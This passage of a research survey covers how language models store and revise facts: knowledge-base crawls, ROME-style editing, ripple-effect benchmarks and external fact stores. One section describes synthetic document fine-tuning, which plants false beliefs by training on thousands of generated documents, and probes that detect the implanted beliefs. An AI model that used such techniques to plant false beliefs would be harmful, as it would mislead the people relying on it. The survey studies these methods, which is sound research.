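3. Ask for facts about each of them, and repeat with the new names that come up.
4. Merge relations that seem to mean the same thing.

In 27 hours, the program queried the model about 5.8 million names and got 101 million triplets about 2.9 million of them. The project cost $3,500, including trial runs. Most subjects had either about 10 triplets or about 50. These round numbers suggest that the number of triplets depends partly on how the model responds to the request, not only on how much it has stored.

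*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) checked the consistency of a later version of GPTKB, extracted from GPT-4.1. One simple test uses symmetric relations such as marriage. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse must also be true. A database can guarantee this with a single rule, but GPTKB often contained only one direction. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the missing direction in 100 marriages, it gave the right name in 9 cases, a wrong name in 78 and no name in 13.

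A failure of recall seems more likely than the audit's conclusion that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. GPT-4.1 presumably encodes the fact that marriage is mutual, but it may recall a celebrity's spouse and have almost nothing stored under the spouse's own name. The researchers also chose marriages that were already missing one direction, so the 9% doesn't apply to marriages in general. Still, for those couples, GPTKB records the marriage in one spouse's entry but not the other's.

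Some of the inconsistencies come from how the researchers assembled the knowledge base. For instance, the program merged "founder" with "founder of", which made it look as if companies had founded people. It also confused different things with the same name. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) addressed this by using context to tell such things apart during the crawl. That version has 38.4 million triplets about 1.6 million subjects. Other inconsistencies seem to come from the model itself, which sometimes gave names under "children" and sometimes a number.

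### Would another crawl find the same facts?

A list extracted in this way would be of little use if it changed with every attempt. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested how much the results change, using small crawls limited to one topic each, in history, entertainment and finance. They varied the starting subject, the language, the model and the randomness of its answers.

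Most crawls ended on their own, though this depended on the model. The results were similar when the starting subject or the randomness changed, but less so when the language or the model did. Even repeating a crawl with the same set-up did not reliably produce the same list. The sensitivity to language fits what Bandarkar and colleagues found for single questions. A crawl in English therefore gives an incomplete picture of what a model can recall in other languages.

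Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write encyclopedia articles, rather than triplets, from memory. All three started from Vannevar Bush and followed the links in their own articles. Of the subjects covered in the first 120,000 or so articles by each model, only 7.3% appeared in all three collections, which means that about 17% of each model's articles had counterparts in both of the others. This overlap measures whether the models wrote about the same subjects, not whether they agree about facts. The models might also have written about many of the missing subjects if the crawls had continued.

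### How much of it is true?

GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles. Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of them at random and found Wikipedia pages for 567 of the subjects. They had another model split each article into up to ten claims and compare these with the Wikipedia page. The page supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%, and the other 30.5% could not be verified from it. (An earlier version of the paper gave 74.7% as the supported share.)

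Saeed and Razniewski interpret the low rate of contradiction as a sign that the model's claims are mostly true even when Wikipedia can't confirm them. An example in their companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), gives this some support. In an article about a yearly conference on computational linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and had nothing on the other six, but other websites confirmed five of those six.

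But a made-up detail about an obscure subject would also rarely contradict anything. If GPT-5-mini invents the year a minor official left school, a short Wikipedia page is unlikely to include the correct year. The share of supported claims fell from 94.0% for subjects one link away from Vannevar Bush to 56.0% for subjects six links away, while the share of contradicted claims stayed at 2% or less. Both explanations predict this pattern, because distant subjects tend to be obscure. For subjects with no Wikipedia page, a search of selected websites supported 57.6% of the claims for which it found usable evidence.

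This method also checks each claim against outside sources, not against the model's other articles. If two articles gave different birth dates for the same person and Wikipedia had neither date, both claims would count as unverifiable.

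## If one fact is changed, do the facts that follow from it change too?

Researchers test this with knowledge editing, which changes a model's parameters so that it gives a different answer about one fact. If a model is edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but has stored the tower's country separately, it may still answer "France" when asked which country the tower is in.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

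Meng and colleagues built an editor called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the matrix W that holds the neurons' fixed vectors in one MLP layer as an associative memory, and replaces the value that W returns for one key. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the editor would:

1. Choose a layer in the middle of the network. Causal tracing suggested this region, although it later proved no help in choosing the best layer for a given fact.
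2. Find the key. The model reads about 50 short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower". The average of the neurons' activations at the last token of the name is the key k.
3. Find the new value. The editor searches for a vector v that makes the model say "Rome" when v replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that it remains a tower.
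4. Change the matrix so that k returns v.

The last step takes a single formula:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v. The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is one column times one row.

C describes which directions keys usually point in, measured on Wikipedia text. A small example without C shows why it matters. Suppose the tower's key is (1, 0), Paris is (0.6, 0.8) and Rome is (0.8, −0.6). The editor then adds Rome minus Paris, or (0.2, −1.4), to the first column of W. If the Louvre's key is (0.28, 0.96), it overlaps with the tower's by 0.28, so the Louvre's output moves 28% of the way from Paris to Rome. The output still matches Paris better than Rome, by 0.72 to 0.28, but the edit has weakened a fact it was not meant to change. C⁻¹ reduces such damage by steering the change away from directions that many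 other keys use.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements to which GPT-2 XL had assigned low probability. After all or nearly all edits, the model rated the new answer as more probable than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it rated that answer as more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing.

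However, v is chosen only to make the model answer "Rome". Whether it also leads to "Italy" depends on chance and on the layers above. A question that describes the tower without naming it may never produce the key. Meng and colleagues say that their edits work in one direction, so changing a statement that begins with Seattle and ends with the Space Needle requires a separate edit.

Editing one fact can change what a model writes about related facts. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. These details fit the new field, but the model had made them up.

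### Six tests around one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether the consequences of an edit hold. It contains edits to recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. One of the six tests checks that the edit also applies to "Prince Roger Nelson", and another checks that the model still names Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson. The other four appear below, with the average scores of three editing methods on GPT-2. MEMIT extends ROME to many edits at once, and MEND uses a second network trained to turn an ordinary training correction into a local edit.

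| What the model should answer after the edit | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences: Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Facts about the new answer: the profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Facts reached from elsewhere: the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Facts that should stay the same: Prince's mother | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

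Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. An editor that left facts such as the identity of Prince's mother unchanged would therefore have scored 100% in the last row. So the edits failed to change facts that depended on the edited fact, and also damaged facts independent of it.

In a sample of 200 questions that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model got wrong after ROME edits, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. It avoided answering in 45% of cases, with words such as "unknown", and gave a wrong name or unrelated text in the rest.

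Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better than changing the parameters. When the prompt introduced the fact with "Imagine that", the same Llama model scored 29 points higher on average than with ROME, and GPT-3 scored between 78% and 90%. These models could evidently work out many consequences of a fact given in the prompt. But for popular subjects, GPT-3 got only 31% of the logical consequences right, partly because it often declined to answer.

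One likely reason for the difference is that editing the tower's city doesn't change what the model learned from reading "the Eiffel Tower in France", whereas a sentence in the prompt can override both the city and the country.

### Newer editors

Editing methods have since become better at leaving other facts unchanged. *SUIT* (2025) compared three of them on 100 edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits. AlphaEdit changes the matrix only in directions that the keys of other facts hardly use. SUIT, the paper's own method, also restricts which directions an edit may affect.

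| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, another name for the subject | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Other right answers to the same question kept | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject unchanged | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |
| Facts about the new answer | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Logical consequences | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Facts reached from elsewhere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

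The gains are large in the first two rows and small for logical consequences. The zeros look suspicious, given that MEMIT scored 39.1% on this kind of question in GPT-2. They may result more from how few questions were left after filtering than from the editors.

The benchmark has other weaknesses. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9% of the questions about consequences, the answer appears word for word in the edit. The question about the siblings of the record label's founder is an example, since a model that had only become more likely to output "Nicholas Carminowe" would pass. The scores also cover only successful edits, so two editing methods may be scored on different questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) encountered this problem with models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. MEMIT often failed to make the edit when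 a name had several tokens, which left few shared edits on which to compare ripple effects.

Some newer methods try to update the facts that follow from an edit. PropMEND trains a network to produce parameter changes that also make the model answer related questions correctly. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find other facts that an edit implies, and edits those too. This may be useful in practice, but the method derives the implied facts for the model and then writes them in.

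### What should follow from an edit?

Low scores count against a model only if the right answers are known, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that often they aren't. For example, an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots doesn't determine whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. Similarly, if an edit makes it false that the British prime minister lives at 10 Downing Street, it doesn't determine the new address. Philosophers have worked on this problem, called belief revision, for decades without agreeing on a solution.

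The same problem arises with an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It follows that the tower is in Italy, but not whether it stood in Paris in 1889. It did if somebody later moved it to Rome, but not if Gustave Eiffel's company built it there in the first place. An edit written as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Rome" contains no source, date or explanation that would help a person decide.

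This objection seems right about many edits, but it doesn't explain away the worst results on RippleEdits. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince must also be Carminowe's sibling, whatever else is true, and Prince's mother should stay the same. The objection applies better to the benchmark's looser examples, such as the suggestion that the footballer Lionel Messi's country of residence changes when he joins a new team.

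Hase and colleagues also doubt that models have learned any procedure for revising beliefs, since pretraining never requires a model to retract something it has learned. They point out that if a model is more like a database than a person, its developers are responsible for keeping it consistent.

To get tests with definite answers, they trained a small model (83 million parameters) on 100,000 facts about a partly invented world, in which some facts make others more likely. For instance, where a person was educated affects their probable occupation. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from each edit. When they changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates was educated, the ideal reasoner's best guess about her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the edited sentence every time, but when a second fact should have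 changed too, it gave the new answer only 1% of the time.

The 1% is a less serious failure than it seems. The ideal reasoner predicts an occupation only from the place of education, ignoring every sentence in the training text about what Coates herself did. A person who learned that a film producer had gone to a different university would be very unlikely to conclude that she was a politician. The edits also used rank-one fine-tuning rather than ROME, and the model was poor at logic even before editing. For example, it did not assign sensible probabilities to a statement and its negation.

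### Forty thousand documents about cake

Training on text that treats a false fact as true is a much slower way to change a model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) compared this approach with AlphaEdit and with prompting. One of their 24 false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, then had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They call this synthetic document fine-tuning.

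The description specifies many details that a one-line edit leaves open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model used the false fact in tasks that didn't ask about it. They had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Models trained on the documents generally acted on the false fact, except in some cases where it was absurd. Models that had the fact in their prompt also generally acted on it. AlphaEdit did poorly, often inserting only one aspect of a fact.

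AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage here because it takes a subject and a short answer, so Slocum and colleagues had to split a long story into single sentences. Giving it more versions of each sentence didn't help. The documents also had an advantage because the descriptions they were based on included implications of the false fact, so some of what looks like reasoning about bakeries may be recall of a document. But the models also applied some facts to distantly related questions. The false law of gravity affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

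The variety of the documents mattered most for these indirect questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved how well the models used the fact in other contexts. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied text had a similar benefit for new facts.

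The experimenters then pressed the models to give up the false fact. In one test, they told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Models trained on documents containing the fact mostly kept it, and some argued that the second model should accept it too, while models that had only read it in a prompt often gave it up. Longer reasoning also made little difference. After training on the cake documents, Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning that 350 °F was common advice but still answered 450 °F.

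Training implanted absurd facts less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a text about it. In a knowledge base, this would count as incoherence.

Slocum and colleagues also tested models' activations with a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. It classed most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did much the same for facts given only in a prompt, which models abandoned under pressure. A "true" reading from this probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

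A stricter probe, trained on a smaller Llama model to detect implanted falsehoods, caught most of them. It missed the most plausible ones, including all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended. The model had presumably learned nothing about those events that conflicted with the false claims.

So changing one fact can also change the facts that follow from it, but this takes a lot of generated text. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of documents for one fact, which cost around $80 to generate with the model they mostly used. The belief usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

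### When the training text contradicts itself

The documents about cake all agreed with one another, but ordinary training text often contradicts itself. A database can reject a second birthplace for the same person, but training has no such check, so a model may learn both.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied what happens inside a model that has done so. They invented 1,000 people with two biographies each, identical except for the university or the employer, and another 1,000 people with only one biography each. They continued pretraining four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, on all these biographies. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model without the contradicting biographies.

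The researchers then converted the activations at each layer into predictions to see how certain the model was. In GPT-2 XL, both copies became steadily more certain until layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy with consistent data kept growing more certain of a single answer, while the other became uncertain again as the competing answer gained probability. The copies of the other three models diverged in the same way in their late layers.

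The competing answers become visible in the last layers, but earlier layers may have retrieved them while processing the name, so this doesn't show that the two facts are stored in the last layers. Pham and colleagues found no attention heads that settle contradictions in general. They suggest that a model may store the two versions in separate circuits, which then compete.

Pham and colleagues could sometimes change which of two contradictory answers the model gave by replacing the output of one attention layer with that from a copy trained on consistent data. At layer 44 of GPT-2 XL, this worked for 21.4% of the invented people but only 9.4% of cases about real people, places and events. They planted the contradictions in the real cases too, by substituting a wrong answer in a passage and training on both versions. Contradictions that a model picks up from the web may behave differently.

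The real cases came from DynamicQA, a collection of facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, on the same collection, a false passage in the prompt shifted models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. Supplying an update in the prompt may therefore work least well for facts that change regularly, which need updates most often.

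### Keeping the facts somewhere else

Deleting a fact is also hard, since many unlearning methods seem only to hide it. A more drastic approach is to prevent the model from storing the facts at all.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, did this with small models trained on Wikipedia. They used a language model to mark the facts in the text and copy them into a database of 54.6 million triplets. Before "August 15, 1769" in a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, the training text now contained a lookup for (Napoleon, Birth Date) and its result. The training loss became

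L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

with mₜ = 0 for the tokens of a looked-up value and 1 for nearly everything else. The model therefore gains nothing by storing Napoleon's birth date, but it does gain by learning when to look something up and what to ask for. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest entry and inserts the value.

The model, which has 382 million parameters, got 31.9% of the claims in its biographies right. An ordinary model trained on the same text got 14.0%, and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters got 34.0%. On questions about obscure subjects, the model scored 50.8% and the ordinary model 22.7%. The two did about equally well on general tests of language understanding. With the database switched off, the model's score on biographies fell to 12.8%, so most of the gain came from the database.

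Zhao and colleagues could make the model forget invented authors by deleting the entries about those authors, with no further training and no loss elsewhere. An ordinary model with a search tool is different because it still stores its own version of many facts and may use that instead of the search results.

Many facts don't fit into triplets, and a badly worded query finds nothing. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed both the triplets and the written query. When the model needs a fact, it produces a special marker, and the program compares the model's activations at that point with stored vectors. The closest vector is linked to a piece of text copied from a document, and the model continues from that text. Training teaches the model to give matching vectors to a gap in a document and to a question that the missing text would answer.

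A version with 360 million parameters scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, but only 0.5% with the store switched off. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 1.3%. On the public leaderboard, 21.7% is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with these larger models is somewhat uneven because they answered without a store to consult, but it shows how few parameters a model needs if it can look facts up.

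The method requires marking up the whole training corpus, running the model over it to build the index, and keeping the index available whenever the model runs. The largest store had about 2.2 billion entries, and Feldman and colleagues had to compress its vectors to fit them in memory. Each lookup also lengthens the text that the model processes. Most of the model's errors on questions about obscure subjects came from retrieving the wrong entry. Some facts still ended up in the parameters, and both teams worked only with small models.

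Keeping facts in an external store doesn't guarantee that changing one fact will change those that follow from it, either. Both teams' main experiments tested deletion, not whether correcting one entry changes the answers that depend on it. In Zhao and colleagues' store, changing the Eiffel Tower's city would leave a separate entry for its country unchanged. Feldman and colleagues' store may be harder to correct, because it keeps pieces of text from every document that states a fact. Its Wikipedia version alone has about 240 million entries, and an editor who wanted to change the tower's city to Rome would have to find every entry that places it in Paris.
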